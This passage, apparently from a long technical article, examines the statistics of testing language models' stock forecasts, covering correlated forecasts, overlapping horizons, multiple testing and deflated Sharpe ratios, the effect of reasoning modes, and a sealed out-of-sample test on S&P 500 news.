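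A ρ of 0.2 is reasonable for a model that gives nearly all stocks the same answer. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* reports that market and sector movements explain 25.3% of the variance in S&P 500 stocks' daily returns. If returns are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.25 between two stocks' returns means a correlation of about 0.16 between their directions. But 0.2 is probably too high for Sonnet, which predicted "up" in about a third of its cases. When the whole market falls, its correct "down" predictions partly offset its wrong "up" predictions.

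The ICs provide a rough check. If stocks were independent, an IC computed from 298 of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.058 across dates. The standard deviation of Sonnet's IC was 0.16 to 0.20, depending on the horizon, so its variance was about 8 to 12 times as large. Using that range as the design effect lowers Sonnet's S from 4.2 to between 1.2 and 1.5, and using the design effect for ρ = 0.2 lowers it to 0.5. Sonnet's lead over chance is not significant in either case.

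A simpler method is to treat each date as one observation. The ICIR that Hu and colleagues report is the average IC divided by its standard deviation across dates. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of dates gives a t-value for the average IC:

t = ICIR × √dates.

| Model | Stocks | Dates (inferred) | S, if all forecasts were independent | t of the average IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | S&P 500 | 17 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
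| Gemini 2.5 Flash | S&P 500 | 17 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | CSI 300 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CSI 300 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CSI 300 | 16 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CSI 300 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | CSI 300 | 16 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | CSI 300 | 16 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | CSI 300 | 16 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro on the S&P 500 stocks has a significant average IC, which is evidence that it ranked those stocks better than chance. This isn't evidence that it predicted their direction, because its accuracy of 51.3% was lower than that of the "always up" baseline.

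A high t-value makes luck unlikely but doesn't rule out leakage, because a model that remembers which stocks rose will rank them well on date after date. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, showed this by planting a trading strategy that could see future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every statistical test. Gemini 2.5 Pro could remember the test window because it came out afterwards. Its t-value of 3.3 can't be read as skill until the test is repeated with masked charts or on dates after the model's cutoff. Its t-value of 0.5 on the Chinese stocks would fit a better memory of American companies, but the difference between its two average ICs could be due to chance.

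Several models that agree are not independent observations either. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. In the 177 scored cases where all three made a call, the correlation between two models' correctness averaged 0.96. A correlation this high is expected, because about 96% of the joint calls were unanimous recommendations to buy. The design effect for three voters is 1 + 2 × 0.96 = 2.92, so the three models were equivalent to 3/2.92, or 1.03, independent models. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model, whereas three independent models with the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

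Asking a model the same questions again does not add outcomes. Guo and colleagues ran each model three times on the same 396 tasks. Averaging the three runs reduces the effect of answers that change between identical calls, but the average still rests on at most 396 independent outcomes.

### Overlapping horizons

A model that forecasts returns over the next 20 trading days, every day for a year, makes about 250 forecasts. But forecasts made on consecutive days share 19 of their 20 days, and a one-day market crash affects 20 forecasts in a row. The year contains only about 12 separate 20-day periods.

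Spacing the forecasts as far apart as the horizon, as Hu and colleagues did, avoids the overlap but discards some data. The alternative is to keep all the forecasts and correct the standard error. The usual correction, by Newey and West, adds up how strongly the scores on nearby dates are related. With c(0) for the variance of the daily scores and c(k) for the covariance between scores k days apart, the squared standard error of their average is

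(1/n) × [c(0) + 2 × Σ (1 − k/(L + 1)) × c(k)], summed over k = 1 to L.

L is the largest gap the researcher allows for, often the horizon minus one. The weights shrink as the gap grows, which keeps the variance estimate from going negative but also makes the correction too small here. For a model that always predicts "up" and is scored by the 20-day return, the covariance falls steadily from c(0) to zero over 20 days, and the true variance of the average is about 20 times what it would be if the observations were independent. With L = 19, the formula gives only about 13 times that value, so the standard error is about 18% too low.

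A block bootstrap is another option. The researcher draws random blocks of consecutive dates, keeps all the forecasts made on each date together, and joins the blocks into an artificial sample as long as the original. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result varies. The method also works poorly if the data contain only a few blocks.

Zhang's results show that statistical significance can depend on how the confidence interval is calculated. One trading policy bought on a combined signal from the three models and sold when DeepSeek gave a sell signal. When each call was scored over a 20-day window, the policy earned 4.90% more per window than its exposure to the Nasdaq-100 index explained. The bootstrap interval, −0.84% to 6.13%, included zero, but the Newey-West interval did not. The calls cover about nine months, so both intervals are based on only about eight non-overlapping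 windows.

The Pesaran-Timmermann test has the same weakness. In *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014) report that it indicates skill far too often when successive observations are related, and they propose a bootstrap instead. Pesaran and Timmermann's later test, in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-category Variables*, allows for such dependence.

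### The best of many tries

All these calculations assume one test, planned in advance. In practice, researchers may try several prompts, models, horizons and thresholds for counting a move as a rise. Five prompts, two models and two horizons already make 20 variants. If none has any skill and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly good, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%,

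assuming the variants are independent. The best of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above 50%. That is an accuracy of 56% in a test of 250 days, or 62% in a test of 60 days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tries, so at the 5% level each of 20 variants would need a p-value below 0.25%. Holm's method applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's t-value of 3.3 over 17 dates has a p-value of about 0.5%. A Bonferroni correction for the nine results in the table raises this to about 4%, which is still significant. But its rank IC has a t-value of 2.9 and a corrected p-value of about 10%.

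*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* followed its main test with a deliberate search for conditions, such as the type of news or agreement between models, under which news readings might predict a stock's move after the market opened. The search covered 75 combinations of a model and a condition. To pass, a combination needed a positive effect in two separate quarters, with a t-value of at least 1 in each and at least 2 overall. If the combinations were independent and had no predictive value, about one would pass. Eight passed, with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs in the second quarter. In the following seven months of data, five of the eight effects changed sign and the other three were small. The combinations shared stocks and dates, so a lucky quarter could have helped many of them at once.

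Checking the results repeatedly while a test is running is another form of multiple tries. A researcher who checks five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the result is significant, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Wang notes that stopping early is tempting with commercial models because every query costs money.

His solution is an imaginary bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that each of the model's forecasts is right. In a simple version, the capital grows by 10% when the model is right and shrinks by 10% when it is wrong. If the model is only guessing, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks. With a true accuracy of 55%, the capital would reach 20 after about 600 independent forecasts on average. If many forecasts share a date, the bettor has to place one bet on all of them together.

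### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Trading results need a similar correction. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the one expected from the best of N unskilled strategies:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard errors on a normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. For N = 20, the part in square brackets is 1.9. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then a probability:

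DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃·SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)].

T is the number of returns, and SR is the Sharpe ratio per period, not per year. g₃ measures the skewness of the returns, and g₄ measures how often extreme returns occur. For normally distributed returns, g₃ is 0 and g₄ is 3. A strategy that often makes small gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss has a negative g₃, which increases the denominator and weakens the evidence.

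Suppose a strategy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2, or 0.126 a day, over 250 days with normally distributed returns. If it was the only strategy tried, SR₀ is zero and the formula gives 97.6%. If it was the best of 20 strategies whose Sharpe ratios differed only by luck, SR₀ is 0.120 a day and the formula gives about 54%.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* logged 545 trials before evaluating its strategies. Over a test of 140 trading days, the best of 545 strategies with no skill would be expected to reach a daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.26 by chance, or 4.1 annualized. The strategy that came closest to this level had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.50 after costs and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.024.

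The correction depends on an accurate value of N, the number of variants tried. Zhang documents at least eight variants of the trading policy but did not record the total. Gencay's system avoids this problem by having the LLM submit every strategy through a program that logs it. Counting every variant can make the correction too strict, because two prompts that differ by one word produce nearly the same trades. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimate of the number of effectively independent trials.

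A researcher who specifies a single strategy in advance barely needs to deflate its Sharpe ratio for repeated tries, but still needs enough data. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years of data. Detecting a true ratio of S with 80% power therefore takes about (2.8/S)² years, or 8 years for a ratio of 1 and 31 years for a ratio of 0.5. FinMem's ratio of 2.68 on Tesla came from half a year of trading, which puts it about 1.9 standard errors above zero. Tesla was also one of five stocks in the original test.

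## Reasoning mode: does thinking longer help?

Researchers can also vary how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning often improves accuracy in mathematics and programming, where the model can find and correct a wrong step. The benefit is less obvious for stock prices, because reasoning adds no new information. It can only help the model make better use of information in the prompt or memorized in training.

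### Direct answers, steps and reasoning models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In a direct answer, the model writes the forecast straight away. With a chain-of-thought prompt, like the one VISTA used with charts, the model writes intermediate steps first. It might describe the trend and then the news, and the forecast then depends on that description.

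Reasoning models don't need such a prompt because developers train them to write long intermediate text before answering. This training largely uses problems with checkable answers. Developers often hide the intermediate text from the user, but the user can usually adjust its length with a token limit or a setting such as "low" or "high".

More reasoning doesn't always help, even when the answer is in the text. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) compared models and prompts on labeling the sentiment of financial text, and GPT-4o without a chain-of-thought prompt agreed most closely with human labels. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step also barely reduced its extrapolation from past index returns.

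### Why Sonnet and Haiku are a poor comparison

In the chart test by Hu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they label "thinking", was two percentage points more accurate on the CSI 300 stocks than Claude Haiku 4.5, which has no such label. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because these are two different models.

But Sonnet is also a larger model than Haiku, and the two may have different training data and cutoffs. Hu and colleagues also tested Sonnet on fewer dates. Rescoring Haiku on only the dates both models covered would remove that difference. To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers would have to run Sonnet on the same charts with reasoning on and off.

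The comparison between the two Gemini models has the same problem, although their CSI 300 samples are equally large. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking, beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking, by 1.3 points on the CSI 300 stocks but trailed it by 0.1 points on the S&P 500 stocks.

### Changing only the reasoning

In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) compared different reasoning levels within the same model, using DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept the prompt, data and trading rules the same at every level. The main comparison was between low reasoning and none. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off completely, so they compared low with "minimal" instead.

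On each of 241 trading days in 2024, the models scored the same 100 heavily traded US stocks, in four batches of 25, by expected relative return over the next five trading days. They did this with three kinds of input:

- **Numbers:** 16 measures such as past returns, volatility and trading volume, each ranked against other stocks, with no company names.
- **Identifiable news:** up to three articles per stock, published between the previous day's close and 9 a.m. About 30% of the stock-days had no article.
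- **Masked news:** the same articles without company names, tickers, dates or publishers.

A portfolio bought the ten stocks with the highest scores, sold short the ten with the lowest, and held these positions for five days. The results therefore concern the ranking of stocks, not the direction of an index. Trading cost 10 basis points each way. The table shows how much low reasoning changed the portfolio's return after costs, in basis points a day, with 95% intervals in brackets.

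| Model | Numbers | Identifiable news | Masked news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 (−7.2 to 19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to 9.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 (−2.5 to 9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to 4.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 (−6.2 to 7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to 7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to 6.2) |

All nine intervals include zero, so none shows a material benefit by the standard Chen and Wang set in advance, which required the whole interval to be above 0.25 basis points a day.

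However, the test was very unlikely to detect a benefit of realistic size. Even the most precise of the nine comparisons had 80% power only for effects of at least 6.2 basis points a day, or about 16% a year. Detecting an effect of 0.25 basis points a day with the same power would take about 615 times as much data (6.2/0.25, squared), or nearly 600 years of it. The nine estimates average +1.2 basis points a day, or about 3% a year, but the standard error of that average would be about 1.4 basis points even if the estimates were independent. Chen and Wang say they found no reliable benefit, which is a weaker claim than saying the effect is zero.

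The estimates also changed a lot within the year. With numbers as input, low reasoning lowered DeepSeek's returns by 10.0 basis points a day in the first half of 2024 and raised them by 20.7 in the second. This change was not significant after correction for the 18 such comparisons that Chen and Wang made.

The settings also produced different amounts of reasoning. The reported totals imply that GPT used about 92 reasoning tokens per task at the low setting, or fewer than four per stock. Gemini used at most about 2,000 per task, and DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 across its three reasoning levels. GPT's results therefore essentially compare no reasoning with very little reasoning.

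Of the 18 portfolios at the two reasoning levels, 13 lost money after costs, and the best earned 2.16% a year, so reasoning neither produced nor ruined a profitable strategy. The models are newer than the test year, 2024, so their training data may cover it, but any memory of that year did not make them good at picking stocks.

### How identical calls produce different portfolios

Running the same model again with the same prompt can change the portfolio. As Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) explain, a language model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. An early difference can change everything the model writes afterwards.

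Small changes in the scores matter most near the portfolio's cutoff. Suppose the portfolio holds the ten highest-scoring stocks, and the tenth and eleventh have scores of 0.62 and 0.61. If a second run gives them 0.60 and 0.61, the investor sells the first and buys the second because of a 0.02 change in one score.

Chen and Wang measured this on 48 of the 241 dates, chosen without regard to the returns, and ran each model three times in each setting. The table shows the average agreement between two runs for masked news. The last column converts the published overlap into a number of stocks.

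| Model and reasoning level | Correlation between rankings | Shared stocks out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, none | 0.905 | 14.5 |
| GPT, low | 0.915 | 14.7 |
| Gemini, minimal | 0.816 | 12.6 |
| Gemini, low | 0.669 | 10.5 |

No two runs of GPT or Gemini chose the same 20 stocks. This much turnover can occur even when scores are similar across runs. If scores are normally distributed and two runs have a correlation of 0.9, they should share only about 14 of the 20. Gemini's runs agreed less with more reasoning, perhaps because sampling a longer text creates more chances to reach a different answer. GPT's agreement hardly changed, as expected given how few reasoning tokens it used.

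The trading rule may add to the instability because it multiplies each score by 0.5 + 0.5c, where c is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.54 at a confidence of 0.8 and 0.45 at a confidence of 0.5. In a test on news, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza found that confidence calculated from token probabilities identified the more accurate labels and raised a portfolio's Sharpe ratio by about 20%. Confidence stated in words brought no comparable gain.

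The measured benefit of reasoning depends on the run, because the stocks differ between runs and so do their returns. With masked news, low reasoning changed GPT's return by +5.8, −6.7 and −2.4 basis points a day in the three runs, and Gemini's by +1.8, +7.9 and −0.6. A single GPT run could therefore have shown either a gain or a loss.

### Did reasoning harm DeepSeek?

With masked news, low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's performance by an average of 9.0 basis points a day (95% interval 1.8 to 16.2). The reductions in the three runs were 7.5, 9.3 and 10.2 basis points. Chen and Wang classify this as harm.

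The three runs make it unlikely that the loss came from an unusual set of sampled answers, but they all share the same 48 dates and market outcomes. Over the full year, the estimate for DeepSeek with masked news was +1.4. The full-year run is one of the three, so reasoning must have helped on average on the dates outside those 48. The evidence that reasoning hurts therefore comes from only a small part of 2024.

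It also comes from one of nine such comparisons on the 48 dates. The interval implies a p-value of about 1.5%. A Bonferroni correction raises this to about 4% across DeepSeek's three inputs and 13% across all nine comparisons.

DeepSeek was the only model tested at higher levels. Compared with no reasoning, its average returns on the 48 dates changed as follows, in basis points a day:

| Input | Low | High | Maximum |
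|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | −0.5 | −3.4 | −4.9 |
| Identifiable news | −8.5 | −8.7 | −4.1 |
| Masked news | −9.0 | −7.7 | −8.2 |

All nine figures are negative, but the three in each row share a baseline. If the portfolio without reasoning happened to do well on those dates, every level of reasoning would look worse by comparison. At the maximum reasoning level, the intervals for all three inputs include zero.

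The result also depends on the size of the portfolio. Chen and Wang repeated the full-year comparisons with 5, 15 and 20 stocks on each side, for a total of 36 combinations including the original ones. Before correction for multiple tries, reasoning brought a material benefit in only one of them, DeepSeek with masked news and 20 stocks a side, where it added 5.8 basis points a day. This was the study's clearest gain, but the same model and input also produced its clearest loss. About one such gain in 36 would be expected by luck.

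Chen and Wang recommend leaving reasoning at its baseline until a test on the intended task shows a repeatable benefit. Cost is a weak reason to avoid more reasoning, at least for a strategy that trades once a day. The models' fees for the entire study came to $415, and low reasoning added only $0.38 to GPT's bill for a year of numerical forecasts. With low reasoning, Gemini's failures to follow the required format on identifiable news fell from 54 to 14 of 964 tasks, while GPT's on numbers rose from 4 to 14.

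Delay can be a bigger drawback of reasoning. In *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026) had models trade in a simulated market that kept moving while the models reasoned. More reasoning improved their choice of tenders (time-limited offers to trade), but the models also tried to accept tenders that had already expired and were left holding shares they needed to sell.

### Indian stocks and an S&P 500 fund

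*When Reasoning Fails* (Sodha, 2025) reports a worse result for reasoning. Sodha asked GPT-5, with a budget of 512 reasoning tokens, and GPT-4o-mini, without reasoning, to forecast next-day returns on large Indian stocks. The models received numerical indicators for 5, 11, 21 or 36 stocks at a time. The table shows Sharpe ratios after costs, averaged over the test periods and numbers of stocks.

| Method | Sharpe ratio after costs |
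|---|---|
| Ridge regression, a simple linear method | 4.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.47 |
| Random forest, a combination of decision trees | 0.48 |
| GPT-5, with forecasts blended to make them steadier | −0.43 |
| GPT-5 | −5.67 |

This comparison has the same flaw as the one between Sonnet and Haiku. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini come from different generations and differ in much more than reasoning. Running GPT-5 at several reasoning budgets would have been more informative.

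Sodha also found that GPT-5 ranked the stocks less well as their number grew, while GPT-4o-mini's performance stayed fairly flat. The budget was fixed at 512 tokens, about 102 per stock for 5 stocks but 14 for 36, which fits his suggestion that the budget has to grow with the task. But the design also allowed extra indicators for larger groups, so the number of stocks may not have been the only change.

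Guessing should produce a Sharpe ratio near zero before costs, so most of the −5.67 probably comes from trading costs. If GPT-5's forecasts varied more from day to day, its portfolio would have traded more. Sodha did not record each model's turnover, so this explanation is untested.

Theo Sitjar's *Reasoning Into Confidence* (2026) tests a task closer to forecasting the index. According to Chen and Wang, Sitjar switched step-by-step reasoning on and off for a model that traded SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Overall, reasoning improved neither trading performance nor calibration, the match between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

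A test on one fund has only one outcome per date, so a modest benefit is hard to detect. If the versions with and without reasoning disagree on 20% of days, and the reasoning version is right on 55% of those, its overall accuracy is two percentage points higher. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take more than 15 years of daily data.

### When a person checks the reasoning

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper by Ricardo Crisóstomo and Diana Mykhalyuk published by Spain's securities regulator, is more favorable. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score every stock in Spain's Ibex 35 index each month from April 2025 to January 2026. The models made their forecasts before the outcomes occurred, so they could not have memorized them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk then built a portfolio by buying the five stocks with the highest scores and selling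 short the five with the lowest.

They compared three ways of prompting. With the naive prompt, they asked only which stocks would beat the market over the next month. The structured prompt listed 12 measures, such as the price-to-earnings ratio and recent news sentiment, with a weight for each. In the third version, which they call chain-of-thought, a person reviewed the model's answers to the structured prompt and had it correct its mistakes.

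| Prompt | Monthly return above the index | Average t-statistic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.35% | 0.18 | 55.4% |
| Structured | 2.24% | 2.16 | 57.9% |
| Structured, with human review | 3.04% | 2.45 | 57.1% |

The third row measures a person and a model working together, so it is weak evidence on whether a model forecasts better when it reasons longer. The review found real errors. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for the travel technology firm Amadeus. Others treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, or acknowledged a mistake and then kept using the wrong figure.

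It is less clear whether correcting these errors improved the forecasts. Human review raised the average monthly return by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of either average, and accuracy fell slightly. All the figures come from the same ten months. The paper recommends attaching companies' official filings, which raised the naive prompt's return to 1.02% but lowered the return with human review to about 2.0%.

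The review could also have leaked later information into the scores. The portfolios bought their stocks on the first trading day of the month, but the review could continue after that day. Reviewers were supposed to use only information from before the month began, but they could have seen how prices moved after it started. Locking the corrected scores before the market opened on the first trading day would have prevented this.

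The gain from the structured prompt does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that instructions can help. However, the prompt supplied a method for picking stocks as well as steps to follow.

### Explaining a jump and forecasting the next one

The strongest result in favor of reasoning comes from *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (Songrun He, 2025). Songrun He used Qwen3-235B to find the causes of sudden jumps in the US stock market between 1997 and 2020. Most of the jumps occurred overnight, when he tracked the market through S&P 500 futures. Qwen3-235B can run with its reasoning on or off, so the comparison uses the same model throughout.

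For each 15-minute interval with a jump of at least 0.5%, the prompt included the time, the direction and size of the move, and the headlines from the Dow Jones newswire. Qwen had to identify which news had probably caused the jump, or answer that none had. It tied 97.2% of the jumps to news with reasoning, compared with 69.7% without it. Reasoning increased the running time from eight minutes to over two hours.

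These percentages are not accuracies, because there is no list of true causes to check them against. A model that always picked a headline would score 100%. Songrun He read the explanations and found them highly plausible, and 68% of the jumps the model attributed to economic news coincided with a scheduled release of economic data. But plausible explanations are easier to find when the prompt includes the direction of the market move. A useful control would pair headlines from quiet intervals with invented jumps and count how often each mode still named a cause.

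The trading results provide an indirect check. Qwen sorted the jumps into types, such as economic data, company earnings and foreign markets. For each type, Songrun He estimated how strongly individual stocks reacted and built a portfolio exposed mainly to that type of jump. Each December, the strategy chose the type with the best record so far and held that type's portfolio for the next year.

| How the jumps were sorted | Sharpe ratio |
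|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning | 0.95 |
| Qwen without reasoning | 0.39 |
| At random (average of 20 tries) | 0.31 |
| At random (best of 20 tries) | 0.71 |
| The market itself, for comparison | 0.53 |

With reasoning, the labels did better than all 20 random sortings, so they probably grouped the jumps in a meaningful way. Without reasoning, they were little better than random. The gap between the two modes is less certain. The published t-statistics correspond to about 12.6 years of returns, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.28. The difference of 0.56 between the two Sharpe ratios is 1.4 standard errors if the portfolios' returns are uncorrelated, and 2 if their correlation is 0.5. Some of the gap may also come from a difference in how many jumps each mode explained, since fewer labeled jumps make the estimates of stocks' reactions noisier.

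Explaining a jump is a different task from forecasting one. Suppose an employment report causes a jump 30% of the time, while a typical company headline does so 1% of the time. If the market jumps when both appear, the report is about 30 times as likely to be the cause. But if strong employment figures are as likely to push the market down as up, nobody can forecast the direction from the report, however long they reason. A model explaining the jump already knows the direction and only has to search the headlines for a match, and reasoning can improve that kind of search.

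The portfolio holds stocks that are sensitive to a certain type of news and earns the average reward for bearing that risk. It doesn't forecast the next jump either, so its Sharpe ratio of 0.95 is compatible with the results of Chen and Wang, who asked models to predict which stocks would do better over the next five days.

Memory could also have contributed. Qwen3 came out in 2025 and the last of the jumps was in 2020, so its training data probably include later accounts of why markets moved on many of those days. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recall them. Some of this hindsight would be harmless, because an investor choosing a portfolio in December 2010 could also have read commentary on the 2008 crash. But that investor could not have used knowledge from after the choice.

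Songrun He checked for memorization by repeating the final sorting with ChronoBERT, a model whose first version has a training cutoff before 2000, and got a Sharpe ratio of 0.68. But ChronoBERT was trained on Qwen's labels and took Qwen's explanations as input, so anything Qwen had memorized and used when searching for causes could still have affected the sorting. Qwen also defined the types of jump from explanations covering the whole period, which an investor in 2007 could not have done.

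If reasoning helps partly by retrieving memories, it should help more when the model can recognize the case. Chen and Wang's data show no clear sign of this. With low reasoning, Gemini did slightly better on identifiable news than on masked news, while DeepSeek and GPT did slightly worse, but these differences were far smaller than the uncertainty. The equivalent test for the jumps would run Qwen in both modes on market moves after its training cutoff and check whether the gap between 97.2% and 69.7% shrinks.

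## Sealed and later-period tests: what survives

Researchers who can see a test's outcomes may improve the results without meaning to, by keeping the prompts, filters and models that happen to do well. In a sealed test, they fix the whole analysis before looking at the outcomes. Dehkordi and colleagues ran such a test on news about S&P 500 stocks in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*.

### A sealed test on S&P 500 stocks

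Dehkordi and colleagues trained their own model on data from July 2024 to June 2025, used the rest of 2025 to choose among models and filters, and kept January to July 2026 for the final test. They wrote down their hypotheses and trading strategies before they had any model outputs. They then computed a cryptographic hash of the plan and the code, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character in either. A software lock withheld the 2026 outcomes until the plan was final, then released them once and logged every access.

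The test was not perfectly sealed, because the team froze the plan on October 28, 2026, when anyone could have looked up the outcomes. Five of the researchers had also seen average price reactions to news from early 2026 while working on *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, though knowing those averages would do little to help predict which stock moved on which day.

The models received each company's news from the previous close up to 9:15 a.m., 15 minutes before the market opens, without names, dates or mentions of price moves. They gave a probability to each of nine ranges for the stock's move over the next five trading days, from a very large fall to a very large rise. The forecast is the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by these probabilities. For example, a model might put 50% on a rise of 0.75 typical daily moves, 30% on no move and 20% on a fall of 0.75. Its forecast is 0.5 ×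 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.75, or about 0.23 typical daily moves. All moves are relative to the market and the stock's sector, so the results don't measure whether the models can predict the direction of the index.

Most of the models were "decision models", which are closely related to LLMs but return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The main one, Laya-Fin, is an open model that the team trained further on news and returns. The commercial models in the final test were d1-ultra, span-02 and drex-v2.0.

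### The move before the open and the move after it

A stock's return from one close to the next has two parts:

1 + day's return = (1 + overnight return) × (1 + return after the open).

Suppose a stock closes at 100, opens the next day at 104 after good news and closes at 103. It has returned 3% from close to close, with a gain of 4% overnight and a loss of about 1% after the open. A model that predicted a rise from the news at 9:15 is right in a close-to-close test, but a trader who bought at the open and sold at the close lost money.

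The table shows average daily ICs, using ranks. The validation quarter is October to December 2025.

| Model | Whole day, validation | Whole day, test | Before the open, test | After the open, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Laya, without the extra training | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.037 | −0.017 |
| d1-ultra | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| span-02 | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
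| drex-v2.0 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.002 |

The commercial models' forecasts were correlated with the overnight move, with ICs more than four standard errors above zero. If forecasts and moves are normally distributed, an IC of 0.075 corresponds to getting the direction right about 52% of the time. The correlation disappeared after the open. Lopez-Lira and Tang found a drift after the open, but mostly in companies too small for the S&P 500.

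Laya-Fin's IC after the open has a 95% interval of −0.014 to 0.037, so the sealed test doesn't rule out a correlation of about 0.02. A correlation of that size was enough for large returns before costs in the Chinese test by Tan, Wu and Zhang.

The overnight IC also does not measure pure forecasting. Trading before the open starts at 4 a.m., so some of the overnight move had already happened when the models read the news. For d1-ultra, the IC was 0.115 when the latest article came out between 8:00 and 9:15, 0.061 when it came out between 4:00 and 8:00, and an insignificant 0.024 when it came out earlier. Dehkordi and colleagues did not split the move at 9:15. Their result therefore rules out a large profit from buying at the open, but not from trading before it.

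Careless handling of time stamps can turn the overnight move into a false profit. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so they treat a headline from 4:05 p.m. as known at that day's 4 p.m. close. Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect with a simple rule that needs no language model: buy a stock for a day after good earnings news and sell it short for a day after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when news was matched by date and trades were made at the close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when trades were made at the first open after publication. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close.

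### Why the validated signal faded

Laya-Fin's IC for the whole day fell from 0.065 in validation (t = 3.6) to 0.020 in the sealed test (t = 1.7). Some decline was likely, because the team had chosen Laya-Fin for its high validation score, which probably included some luck. Selection can't explain why the commercial models' ICs also fell by roughly half, since nobody had trained them on these returns or used the validation quarter to select them.

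In a later analysis outside the sealed plan, Laya-Fin's IC did not decline on days with a scheduled earnings report. It was 0.125 and 0.106 in the two validation quarters and 0.134 in the test. On all other test days it was 0.013. Even on earnings days, most of the correlation was with the overnight move. For d1-ultra, the IC was 0.238 for the move before the open and 0.034 for the move after it.

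Memory is harder to assess because Laya came out in September 2026 and the commercial models in October, after the test period ended. Masking did not hide the companies well. The commercial models identified them 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for guesses based only on how much news each candidate usually gets. Dehkordi and colleagues had planned to exclude any model above 40%. All the commercial models were above that limit, but the team kept three for comparison.

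A model can recognize a company without remembering its returns. Restoring the names barely changed d1-ultra's IC, from 0.026 to 0.029, and the untuned Laya model, which recognized only 32% of the companies, showed the same split at the open. Dehkordi and colleagues also argue that a model with memory of 2026 would not have done worse in 2026 than in 2025. But training data usually cover older events more fully than recent ones, so weaker memory of 2026 could produce such a decline. A useful baseline is an ordinary LLM with a stated cutoff of April 2024, before either period. Its IC also fell, from 0.052 to 0.001, but it had so few cases that this could be chance.

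The team has registered a cleaner test, using news published from October 22, 2026, after all the models came out. If memory helped the commercial models, their ICs should fall by more than those of the baselines. The test runs for at least three months and includes the January and February 2027 earnings season, so it has no results yet.

### Trading on the sealed forecasts

None of the registered strategies survived trading costs and the deflated Sharpe ratio. The simplest one took long and short positions at the open based on Laya-Fin's forecasts and closed them the same day. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.35 before costs and −6.03 after. Including its market hedge, it traded $4.36 a day for every dollar of capital, so a cost of 10 basis points per trade took about 0.44% of capital a day, or 110% a year. A version that traded only on the most confident forecasts and held until the next day's close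 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.88 before costs and −0.38 after.

The models were no better at judging whether the market had overreacted or underreacted. In 5,021 cases, the day's move was smaller than the news justified by d1-ultra's estimate, but twenty trading days later prices were still about one typical daily move in the wrong direction. The commercial models' stated probabilities for a fall, little change or a rise over five days were also misleading. They differed from the actual frequencies by 21 to 36 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high.

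### Cases selected because they were predictable

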